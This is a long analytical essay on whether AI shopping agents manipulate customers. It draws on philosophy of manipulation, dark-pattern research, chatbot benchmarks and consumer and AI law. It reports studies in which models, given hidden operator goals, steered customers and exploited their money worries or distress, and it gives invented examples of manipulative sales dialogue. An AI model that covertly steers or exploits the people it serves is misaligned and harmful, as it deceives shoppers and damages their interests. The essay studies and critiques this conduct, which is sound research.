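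The accounts differ most clearly on the labelled product, and even supporters of the hidden-influence view could disagree about it. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, because customers are meant to respond without noticing. Shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label learn that someone paid, but not that a product is more likely to be chosen when it is listed first. In the hotel experiment, nobody mentioned order as a reason for their choice. By contrast, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A clear label reveals the objective, so the operator has a better defence under that definition.

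A tone that is equally warm about every product is the easiest case to defend. Noggle compares this sort of influence to dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative even though it gives the interviewer little rational basis for a judgement. Klenk's account is stricter, and could count the warmth as manipulative if an operator chose it purely to raise sales. He has a point, since an even tone doesn't distort the comparison between products but can still affect the decision whether to buy at all. An agent that is equally enthusiastic about ten new pairs of headphones could talk someone into replacing a pair that still works.

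For shopping agents, Klenk's test is the best starting point because we can apply it without knowing what the shopper wanted before the conversation. It also classifies a lot of harmless selling as manipulation, so Noggle's and Sunstein's accounts are still needed to identify the serious cases. Barnhill has argued that, in practice, identifying the feature of an influence that people object to often matters more than agreeing on a definition. In both the first and last cases, that feature is that the operator's earnings determine which things the shopper gets to think about.

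### Whether it matters that the shopper is satisfied

People whom the agent steered towards a sponsored book kept it about as often as people who used ordinary search kept theirs. An operator could argue from this that its customers are happy and that perhaps nobody lost anything.

Susser and colleagues reject this defence because they think the main harm is to the process of deciding. In their view, someone who secretly gets a friend to eat well and exercise still harms the friend, who no longer understands why they act as they do. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. This is a good argument about careers and friendships, but a weaker one about headphones, which many people would happily let someone else choose. However, those people probably haven't agreed to a choice made to suit the operator.

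Outcomes matter more on the welfarist view that Sunstein discusses, which judges actions by their effect on people's wellbeing. On this view, a norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb, justified because people usually know their own interests best. That rule can fail when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the other person's welfare. A shopping agent may know a great deal about headphones and the customer. But an operator that earns twice as much on A has an obvious reason to put its own interests first, so this exception doesn't help it much.

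Satisfaction is also weak evidence of a good outcome. A happy customer usually hasn't tried the headphones they would otherwise have bought, and the agent's questions may have changed the standard by which the customer judges the purchase.

Participants' ratings of the conversation are no better as a guide. In the DeliberationBench experiment, participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most measures, but the six models tested changed people's opinions by similar amounts.

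Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The second answer would be more informative if the shopper first learned why the agent had asked about sound and what B offered. Sunstein writes that people often feel justifiably betrayed when they discover they were manipulated. If a shopper learns both facts and still feels well served, the case against the operator is much weaker, though Susser and colleagues would still object to how the operator influenced the shopper.

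### Whether it matters that human sales staff do the same

Comparing an agent with human sales staff can't show that its conduct is acceptable, because some sales staff manipulate people too. Their tactics also differ widely. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) simulated chatbot conversations using eleven tactics from research on human salespeople, including rational persuasion, consultation, ingratiation and pressure. An operator that defends its agent by pointing to salespeople needs to say which tactics it means.

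A better version of the defence is that shoppers know a sales clerk's job is to sell, so they discount the advice. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Most people understand that a retailer's assistant is meant to sell them something. They may expect more impartial advice from a general chatbot that also helps with their homework or health questions, so one-sided caveats from that chatbot would be a worse breach. It also matters whether the person asked for a recommendation, a distinction that Deol and colleagues build into their conversations. Someone planning a train journey, unlike someone asking for headphones, doesn't expect to hear about products.

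Susser and colleagues give several reasons why digital influence differs from older kinds of selling. Companies can use people's data to find their particular weaknesses, while a shop clerk can read a customer's face but rarely has years of their purchase history. Companies can also adapt what they show each person as they learn more, and people stop noticing technology once they are used to it.

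Some differences, however, favour the agent. It's easier to close a chat window than to walk away from a person who has spent half an hour helping you. An operator can bias millions of conversations with a single instruction, but it can also correct that bias by changing the instruction. Changing the habits of thousands of sales staff is much harder.

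## What research on dark patterns shows about steering

Researchers were studying which website sales techniques go too far long before chatbots began recommending products. They call these techniques dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the operator by leading users to choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for "tricks used in websites and apps" that get people to do things they didn't mean to do, such as signing up for a subscription. A list of specific designs is easier to apply than a philosophical definition of manipulation, and researchers have measured how often shops use these designs and how well they work.

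### How researchers classify the designs

Brignull's first list had twelve types of dark pattern, including confirmshaming, which makes people feel guilty about saying no. In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues sorted examples submitted by Twitter users into five broader strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Gray's later work compared over 200 patterns and identified 64 types in three tiers, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025).

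Many researchers, including Brignull himself, now prefer the name "deceptive design" to "dark patterns" (*Theorizing Deception*, 2024). Others find the new name too vague and point out that "dark" can mean hidden (*Listening to the Voices*, 2024). The new name also doesn't fit designs whose tactics shoppers can plainly see, such as making them click "No thanks, I like paying full price" to decline an offer.

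*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review by Arunesh Mathur and co-authors, found this sort of mismatch throughout the field. Gray's 2018 definition required deception, for example, but his list included nagging, which need not deceive anyone. The review compared 19 definitions and concluded that they express a family of related concerns rather than a single one. It sorted the designs by six attributes. Four change the choices available to users, and two change the information they receive:

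| What changes | Attribute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Asymmetric: one choice takes more effort than another | A privacy setting behind several menus |
| Choices | Restrictive: some choices are missing | Online sign-up but no online cancellation |
| Choices | Disparate treatment: one group gets worse terms | A game that lets richer players pay to skip challenges |
| Choices | Covert: users can't see how the design influences them | A decoy that makes another product look good |
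| Information | Deceptive: users come to believe something false | A deadline that passes without the offer ending |
| Information | Information hiding: users learn something late or not at all | A fee that appears on the last page of checkout |

A design can have one of these attributes without being effective. Decoys are a standard example of a covert design, but they had no general effect on which flights people chose in the experiment described earlier.

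### How common dark patterns are and how well they work

The largest count of dark patterns comes from Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They built a program that visited 11,286 English-language shopping sites, added products to the cart and tried to reach the checkout. It collected about 13 million pieces of text, which the researchers grouped by similarity and then searched for dark patterns.

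"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11% of those examined. Warnings of low stock (632), countdown timers (393) and messages about other customers' activity (313) made up nearly three-quarters of these. There were 169 cases of confirmshaming, but only five of hidden costs. More popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns.

Mathur and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because the program examined only text and only some of each site's pages. It probably missed hidden costs in particular, since these tend to appear at checkout, which the program reached from only 66 of 100 product pages in a trial.

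However, the 11% includes sites whose claims may have been true. The researchers returned to sites with timers every four hours for five days and found that 157 of the 393 timers were false, because the offer continued after time ran out. A timer for a real deadline can pressure shoppers, but it also gives them useful information. The researchers could show deception on only 183 sites, or 1.6% of all sites.

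Some of the shops had installed their false stock counts ready-made. The researchers identified 22 outside companies that supplied dark patterns to shops. Shopping agents could spread a tactic in a similar way, since many retailers may license the same model.

The crawl measured how often shops used these designs but not whether they worked. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* by offering people a service of doubtful value. About 11% accepted when the offer was plain, 26% when it came with mild dark patterns, and 42% when it came with aggressive ones.

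The mild designs more than doubled acceptance without provoking the strong backlash that the aggressive designs did. An operator that wanted to keep its customers might therefore choose the mild version. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild designs than better educated participants were.

These effects can go on the same scale as the bookshop experiment. The bonus from the mild designs is the change in the logarithm of the odds of accepting:

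ln(0.26 / 0.74) − ln(0.11 / 0.89) ≈ 1.0

The same calculation gives about 1.8 points for the aggressive designs. In the bookshop, concealed persuasion also had an effect of about 1.0 points, and ordinary persuasion about 1.8. The match is probably a coincidence, since accepting a dubious service is very different from choosing between free books. But it suggests that an agent's descriptions can influence people as much as designs that lawmakers have begun to ban.

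The most common dark patterns were not the most effective. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well, while messages telling people to act now did not make them more likely to buy. Shops may use these messages mainly because they are easy to add to a page. The messages might also work better on people who already want a product and are still comparing prices, whereas the participants in this study hadn't gone looking for the service they were offered.

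### The same patterns in conversation

A shopping agent can reproduce most of these designs without any buttons or boxes. The lines of dialogue below are invented:

| Pattern | On a website | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | A countdown to a deadline that isn't real | "I can only hold this price until we finish chatting." |
| Shaming a refusal | A button marked "No thanks, I hate saving money" | "That's fine. Not everyone minds getting to work with a headache." |
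| Repeated asking | A pop-up that keeps returning | "Before we look at cases, any more thoughts on the premium pair?" |
| Hiding the cheaper option | A cheaper version that is hard to find on the page | "For a train commute, it really comes down to these two." |
| Loaded question | "Uncheck the box if you prefer not to receive email updates" | "Do you want something that lasts, or just something cheap?" |

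None of the spoken versions depends on layout, so a tool that looks for suspicious buttons in screenshots would miss them all. A text search could find some, such as the first line, which mentions a price and a time limit, but a tester would still have to return later to see whether the price had changed.

The shaming line is harder to find because an agent can insult each customer's choice in new words. The crawl relied on shops using similar wording, such as refusals that begin with "No thanks".

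The other three can look like normal conversation. Repeated asking is noticeable only when someone reads several turns together, especially if the agent gives a new reason for mentioning the premium pair each time. The claim that the choice comes down to two pairs is misleading only if a cheaper pair would also suit the shopper, and the transcript doesn't show what else was in the catalogue. The loaded question is worded like a fair clarifying question, but it assumes that cheap headphones won't last.

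Steering may be even harder for a tester to detect from a transcript when the agent speaks aloud, because the transcript would contain the same words whichever voice the operator chose. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) studies synthetic female voices in Mandarin and treats features of the voice itself as possible dark patterns.

### DarkBench and the limits of early chatbot tests

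Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, made an early attempt to measure dark patterns in chatbots. They wrote 660 prompts in six categories, partly with the help of language models, and gave them to 14 models. Three of the same models then judged whether each answer, including their own, contained the pattern:

| Category | What the test looks for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
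| User retention | Trying to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Agreeing to produce harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its own developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being dishonest to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% |

The average rate was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The researchers designed the prompts to bring out the behaviour, so users would not meet it at these rates in ordinary conversation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

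Only some of the categories apply to shopping. Sneaking does, because an agent often summarises reviews and may make them sound more positive than they are. Harmful generation is an odd fit for the term "dark pattern", since a user who asks for harmful text and gets it hasn't been tricked. Brand bias covers a chatbot that praises its own developer, but not one that promotes headphones for a retailer.

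Kran and colleagues say they derived their categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. They expect that models built for other products might show other patterns, such as confirmshaming or nagging. They also couldn't systematically test the private instructions that operators give their chatbots, so a model with a good score could still use dark patterns once a shop told it what to sell.

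### What models do when an operator gives them a goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. They first checked which option a model recommended without instructions, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until the researchers told it to promote the voucher. It then used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

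Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. The nine open-source models pushed the operator's option in 54% of replies, compared with 14% when given no goal. The Gemini models pushed it in 87% to 91% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never did.

The researchers also tested whether models took advantage of customers' problems. Each message had a matched version that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then calculated how much more the goal increased exploitation when the customer had the problem:

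(with goal − without goal, money tight) − (with goal − without goal, money no issue)

For the open-source models, this came to 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. The newest Gemini model's figures were about two to three times as high. Models usually responded to money worries by presenting the cost as a saving or an investment. The models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they didn't understand the subject than customers who said they did.

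By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers less when they had money worries. In one conversation, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. So the model's developer can limit the effect of an operator's instructions, at least in single replies. Jiang and colleagues did not test longer conversations or measure what customers did.

*CogManip* (2026) covers multi-turn conversations. It criticises earlier tests for leaving out many manipulative strategies, which is a problem for any benchmark built from a list of strategies.

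Dark patterns may also steer the agent. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), a single dark pattern successfully steered agents browsing websites for a user 41% of the time on average. A shopper who lets an agent buy from other shops can therefore end up with an unwanted extra without seeing the page that added it.

### What users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied how people perceive these behaviours. They identified eleven types of dark pattern from 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and language models. Several resemble patterns from websites. Needless follow-up questions, for example, work like obstruction because they take up the user's time, and undisclosed favouritism towards a brand works like sneaking. Excessive flattery pressures people as confirmshaming does, but through pleasant feelings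 instead of guilt.

The researchers then showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral answer for each type. Participants easily spotted a chatbot posing as an authority or pushing a commercial agenda. They often considered flattery, politeness and long answers normal chatbot behaviour, and a few preferred the manipulative answer because it was comforting or convenient. Everyone in the study was under 30 and used chatbots regularly, so the results may not hold for older or less experienced users.

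People notice even less when they have a task to finish. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at set points. Participants could flag anything manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the turns with dark patterns.

Participants with no protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. The study had no comparison group with an honest chatbot, so we can't tell how many of those recommendations people would have followed anyway. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation lowered the rate to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no protection.

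The warnings that worked did not make people significantly better at flagging manipulation. Participants flagged human-like behaviour most often (14% of the time) but followed 73% of the recommendations that came with it. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement 4% of the time and followed 77% of the accompanying recommendations. As in the shopping experiments described earlier, noticing an influence seems to have little to do with resisting it.

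### Where the category fits shopping agents and where it doesn't

Dark-pattern research is most useful for identifying pressure and concealment. It clearly covers false deadlines, shaming and an agent that keeps bringing up the premium headphones. It also applies to an agent that lists the drawbacks of headphones B but not those of headphones A, because the agent is hiding information.

Researchers have usually thought of dark patterns as deliberate designs, but Shi and colleagues also include manipulative behaviour that emerges from training. If a shopping agent learned to shame customers, this would be a dark pattern under their definition even if the operator never asked for it.

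It is much harder to classify an agent that asks shoppers only about sound because pair A has better sound and a higher margin. None of the types named in the crawl or in DarkBench describes this behavior. The question is honest and polite, and the agent asks it once. Every product remains available, and the agent will give the battery life of both pairs to anyone who asks.

The question does have one of the six attributes, covertness, because shoppers are unlikely to realise that answering it can make sound matter more to them. But a question that an impartial agent asks for good reasons can have the same hidden effect. If covertness alone made a question a dark pattern, almost every clarifying question would be one.

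Mathur and colleagues define dark patterns more narrowly, as designs that lead people to decisions they might not make if fully informed and able to choose alternatives. This definition fits a false deadline well, since a shopper who learned the truth would probably take more time. It fits the question about sound less well. A shopper could know every specification of both pairs, be free to buy either, and still choose A because the question had changed how much sound mattered to them.

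A list of dark patterns describes what an agent says, but not the shop's reason for having it say that. Researchers could add "selective questions" to the list, as they have added many other types since 2010, but two shops might ask about sound in exactly the same words, one because commuters keep returning headphones that sound poor and the other because it earns twice as much on A.

Jiang's results show that such cases are hard to tell apart from the conversation alone. The researchers trained software to judge whether a push came from an operator's goal or from the model's own preference. When they told models to hide the goal and give only plain facts, the software did no better than guessing. Training it on examples of other ways to hide a goal helped considerably, but those replies still argued for one option, which a shop that steers through its choice of questions may not need to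 do.

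## Where consumer and AI law draws the line

Under most consumer law, the legality of a sales practice depends much more on its effect on customers than on the seller's reasons for using it. Courts and regulators therefore struggle, as dark-pattern researchers do, to distinguish between two shops that ask the same question for different reasons.

Suppose an operator earns more on headphones A than on headphones B. Its agent might ask shoppers only about sound, where A is better. It might list A first because A's manufacturer paid for the place, and not mention the payment. Or it might give true caveats about B and none about A. Several laws could apply to these practices, though two of them are still only proposals:

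| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cross-border cases |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
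| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | 6% of worldwide turnover, if the Commission enforces it |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 | In force | Usually none for a first violation |
| US AI AGENT Act | Bill before a Senate committee | Civil penalties, possibly for each user affected |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Consumer rules in force since April 2025 | 10% of worldwide turnover |

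### The European test of a distorted decision

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general law on selling to consumers. Under its main test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care and good faith expected of a trader and is likely to "materially distort" the average consumer's behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The directive treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

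No such analysis is needed to show that a hidden payment for first place is unlawful. Since 2022, the directive's list of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher rank. Indirect payments, such as a higher commission for a better place, also count. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so the ban should extend to a shortlist in a chat.

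However, the ban concerns payments for ranking, so a retailer that lists A first because A earns it a higher margin probably doesn't break the rule. If the retailer also hosts other sellers, it must at least explain the main factors behind its ranking.

Giving caveats about B but not A falls under the rules on misleading practices. A trader can mislead people by presenting true statements in a way that deceives them overall, or by leaving out information they need for an informed decision. Courts consider how much space a medium allows, but this agent had room for B's drawbacks. That weakens any defense the operator might offer that a chat has to be brief and that A's drawbacks are on its product page.

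The directive is much harder to apply to the question about sound. Choosing questions by profit margin may well fall short of good faith, but the question makes no claim and hides no fact. The shopper can look up every specification of both pairs, so the operator can argue that the question doesn't impair the shopper's ability to make an informed decision.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside personal loans. The court did not treat these joint offers as unfair in all circumstances, and it required regulators to show that biases were likely to distort decisions materially in the particular case. A regulator could cite the tent experiment as evidence that questions change choices, but it would still need evidence about the agent it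 was investigating.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 looks like a better fit, because it bans interfaces that manipulate users as well as those that deceive them. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes any practice covered by the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law.

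Platforms include marketplaces but not shops that sell only their own stock. The directive covers nearly every way of selling to consumers, so the exclusion applies to most of what happens in a shopping conversation. Article 26 is more useful against paid top placement because it requires platforms to label each advertisement and show who paid for it.

### Why the AI Act's ban rarely reaches shopping

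Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulation outright. An AI system breaks the rule if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
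4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The second condition covers effects as well as aims, so an operator can't avoid it just by saying that its agent learned to steer by itself. One-sided caveats could plausibly meet the first three conditions. The question about sound might too, but shoppers are aware of the question, so anyone arguing that it is subliminal would have to rely on its hidden effect on how shoppers weigh product attributes.

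The fourth condition, significant harm, is the main obstacle. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Someone who pays £30 too much for headphones has lost little and can usually return them. A million such losses would total £30 million, and the Act does mention harm to groups, but it isn't clear that many trivial losses add up to one significant harm. A recital also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

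The threshold is easier to reach when an agent sells loans, gambling or medical products. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the model came close to this when it used an airline customer's lack of money to promote a voucher over a larger refund, but the ban also requires significant harm. The $270 difference would be serious for some people but not for most.

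### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), presented on 11 November 2026, would repeal the 2005 directive and carry its substance over into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

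Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader and remove the exclusion that weakens Article 25. A chat window should count as an interface, because EU law has used that term for software in general. Much would depend on how courts understood "manipulate". If they followed Klenk, proof that the question about sound was chosen on the basis of profit margins could be enough. Courts that followed Susser and colleagues would also ask whether shoppers could easily see the question's effect.

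A blacklist would add ten dark patterns to the practices that are always unfair. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, these include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making it seem that the highlighted option is the only one. An agent that says "it really comes down to these two" while a suitable cheaper pair is in stock might fall under the last. A polite question about sound would not fall under any of the three.

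The proposal also has rules for software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. Under Article 26, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some purchases (such as those above a certain price), or none. But if the provider is paid to propose a contract or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting they chose. Examples in the recitals include sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences (Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026)). So this rule might cover a retailer's preference for its high-margin headphones, which the current ban on hidden paid ranking probably doesn't.

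Alexa for Shopping, which can buy an item when its price drops, would fall under Article 26 if the proposal became law as drafted. An agent that only recommends headphones and sends the shopper to a store might not, because it doesn't conclude a contract. That would be odd, since the agents in the bookshop experiment steered people very effectively even though people made every choice themselves. Article 10 would still apply to such an agent, but unlike Article 26, it doesn't require disclosure of conflicts of interest.

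Under the proposal, a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, as age or disability can, but only if those circumstances are grave enough to impair their judgement, so ordinary money worries may not qualify.

Not everyone agrees that the EU needs a new law. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design. But she argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, which is a reason to prefer a list of bans. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, thinks the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave a gap in the regulation of AI buying agents.

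Present law already covers the unlabelled paid placement and probably the one-sided caveats, so the proposed Digital Fairness Act would mainly make enforcement easier in those cases. Present law does leave a gap on the question about sound, and the proposal might not close it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal still needs careful study.

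### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

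Deception law works well against hidden payments. In 2020, LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other financial products, paid $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it called its rankings objective while selling higher places to lenders. A shopping agent's operator would take a similar risk if it described its recommendations as organic and later sold places among them. One-sided caveats could also be deceptive if they gave a false overall impression of how A and B compare.

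Since the question about sound creates no false belief, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness. US law has an advantage over the AI Act here, because the FTC has held since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Shoppers also can't easily avoid an influence they don't notice. But the FTC would have to identify the injury. A shopper who bought A because of the question is worse off judged by their original weights but better off judged by their new ones. The FTC could cite the higher price they paid, though the operator would answer that they got better sound for it.

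In the largest dark-pattern case so far, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claim that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement included $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty. According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling took four pages and six clicks, and Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

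The case shows that US regulators can punish manipulative design severely, but it is only a partial precedent for shopping agents. The FTC could seek a civil penalty because a separate law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, sets specific rules for subscriptions. No such law covers a biased question about headphones, and under Section 5 alone the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. The Prime pages also looked much the same to millions of people, so the FTC could show a court what customers saw.

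Some state laws are more specific but cover little of a shopping conversation. California bans using a bot to sell something while deliberately misleading people about whether it is human, so the ban doesn't cover an openly artificial agent. A 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots is more relevant. It requires the chatbots to label advertisements and disclose sponsors, and it restricts the use of people's messages to choose or tailor advertisements. A similar rule for shopping would stop operators from selecting advertisements based on a shopper's answer to a clarifying question, which OpenAI's ad system can do.

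### The United Kingdom's guidance on AI agents

The UK implemented the European directive before Brexit and still uses much like the same tests, which are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a company broke these rules and fine it without going to court.

In 2019, after the CMA investigated hotel booking sites, six of them promised to make clear when a hotel's commission affected its place in the results. A shopping agent that hid similar payments would struggle to argue that customers didn't need to know about them. The CMA has also acted against misleading countdown timers and scarcity claims, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into sales promotions at Wayfair and Appliances Direct (Ashurst).

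An agent could make claims about popularity and scarcity more personal. CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes a hypothetical agent that tells a shopper that 78,000 people with the same criteria have seen a product and only three are left. The law would treat false numbers like a false message on a web page. Even if the numbers were true, the shopper would have little way of knowing what "the same criteria" meant.

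The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance for businesses published in March, lists recommending products as one possible use of agents. A business is responsible for its agent just as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent (Lewis Silkin, 2026). A retailer is therefore responsible for any steering its agent learns by itself, whatever the developer intended.

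RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding. Under the guidance, businesses should be open about using an agent, train and test it, monitor it, and fix problems promptly. Telling people they are talking to an AI wouldn't help much with the three practices, because shoppers usually know that already but are less likely to know that the operator earns more on A. Testing and monitoring would be more useful if they covered steering, since a retailer that looked only for false statements would find nothing wrong with the question about sound.

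### Why steering is hard to prove

A regulator investigating an ordinary online shop can save a copy of the page every customer sees, but a shopping agent has a different conversation with each shopper. If an agent comparing two products mentions only product B's short battery life, the shopper can't tell whether it did so because they travel a lot or because B earns the operator less than product A. Each answer may have an innocent explanation, so the bias shows only when someone compares many conversations and finds that the agent hardly ever mentions A's drawbacks. The operator can make that comparison because it has the conversations, but a shopper has only their own.

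*UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026) reports that the CMA listed hidden self-dealing through personalisation among the main dangers of AI agents. People are unlikely to complain about self-dealing they don't notice, so regulators may receive few complaints even if it is common.

Even perfect records would not reveal which shoppers the agent influenced. In the bookshop experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the agent tried to persuade them, compared with 22.4% of those who used search. If persuasion never put anyone off a sponsored book, the share of these buyers who chose it because of the agent is:

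(61.2 − 22.4) / 61.2 ≈ 63%

Nobody can say which buyers make up the 63%. A claimant in a civil court usually has to show that something is more likely than not, and 63% might just be enough. With concealed persuasion, the same calculation gives (40.7 − 22.4) / 40.7, or 45%, which is below the 50% needed. An operator could therefore influence nearly half of the people who buy its sponsored product and still argue that each of them would probably have bought it anyway.

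Regulators have an easier task than individual claimants. Under most of these laws, they need to show only that a practice is likely to mislead consumers or distort their decisions, so evidence about customers in general can be enough. They can also demand internal documents. An instruction to "ask only about sound", found with a spreadsheet of profit margins, would be strong evidence of the operator's purpose, much as the name "Iliad" damaged Amazon's case.

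If an agent learned from sales data to ask about sound, investigators would find no such instruction. Its transcripts wouldn't show how the operator rewarded it either, so investigators would have to experiment on the agent, for example by swapping the margins as described earlier. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing in conversations with moderate accuracy. This might help regulators decide where to look, but it is weak evidence for a large fine.

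European courts can require traders to prove that their factual claims are accurate. An operator may therefore have to support its agent's claim that B needs frequent charging, but this power doesn't cover the agent's questions, which make no factual claims. A law that required operators to record and justify how they choose questions would do more to close this gap.

### The case for a duty of loyalty

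The law could restrict whose interests an agent serves, which would avoid the need to prove what the agent did to shoppers. A duty of loyalty would require the agent to put the shopper's interests ahead of the operator's, as lawyers must do for clients and trustees for beneficiaries. Zac and Gal think such proposals deserve serious consideration, partly because conversational agents influence people through emphasis and framing, while the law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising.

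Two current proposals would do part of this. Legal 500 describes the Digital Fairness Act's rule on payments and conflicts as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would require agents to avoid self-dealing, follow the user's instructions and keep auditable records, and it would bar them from using people's data for advertising. Users couldn't waive these duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

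The best argument for a duty of loyalty is that it covers the operator's reason for having its agent ask a question. If an operator has its agent ask about sound because A earns it more, the operator breaks the duty even if the wording is neutral and nobody can identify a shopper who lost money. English courts have long applied a strict version of this duty to trustees and their advisers. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a solicitor who advised a trust used information from that role to buy shares in a company. He acted honestly and the trust also made money, but the House of Lords ordered him to hand over his profit because the beneficiaries had not given informed consent. Under a rule this strict, regulators would not have to prove what a shopper would otherwise have bought.

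People also want loyalty from an agent that acts for them. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. The court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. If the law treats an agent's visit to a shop as the user's own, it seems reasonable to expect the agent to act in the user's interest.

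### The case against it

A strict duty could make shopping agents more expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which some people won't pay. Britain tried something similar with financial advice when it stopped advisers from taking commission on new investment sales at the end of 2012. A government review in 2016 found that many people with modest savings could not get advice they could afford. Shopping advice should cost much less to provide, but people may also be less willing to pay for it.

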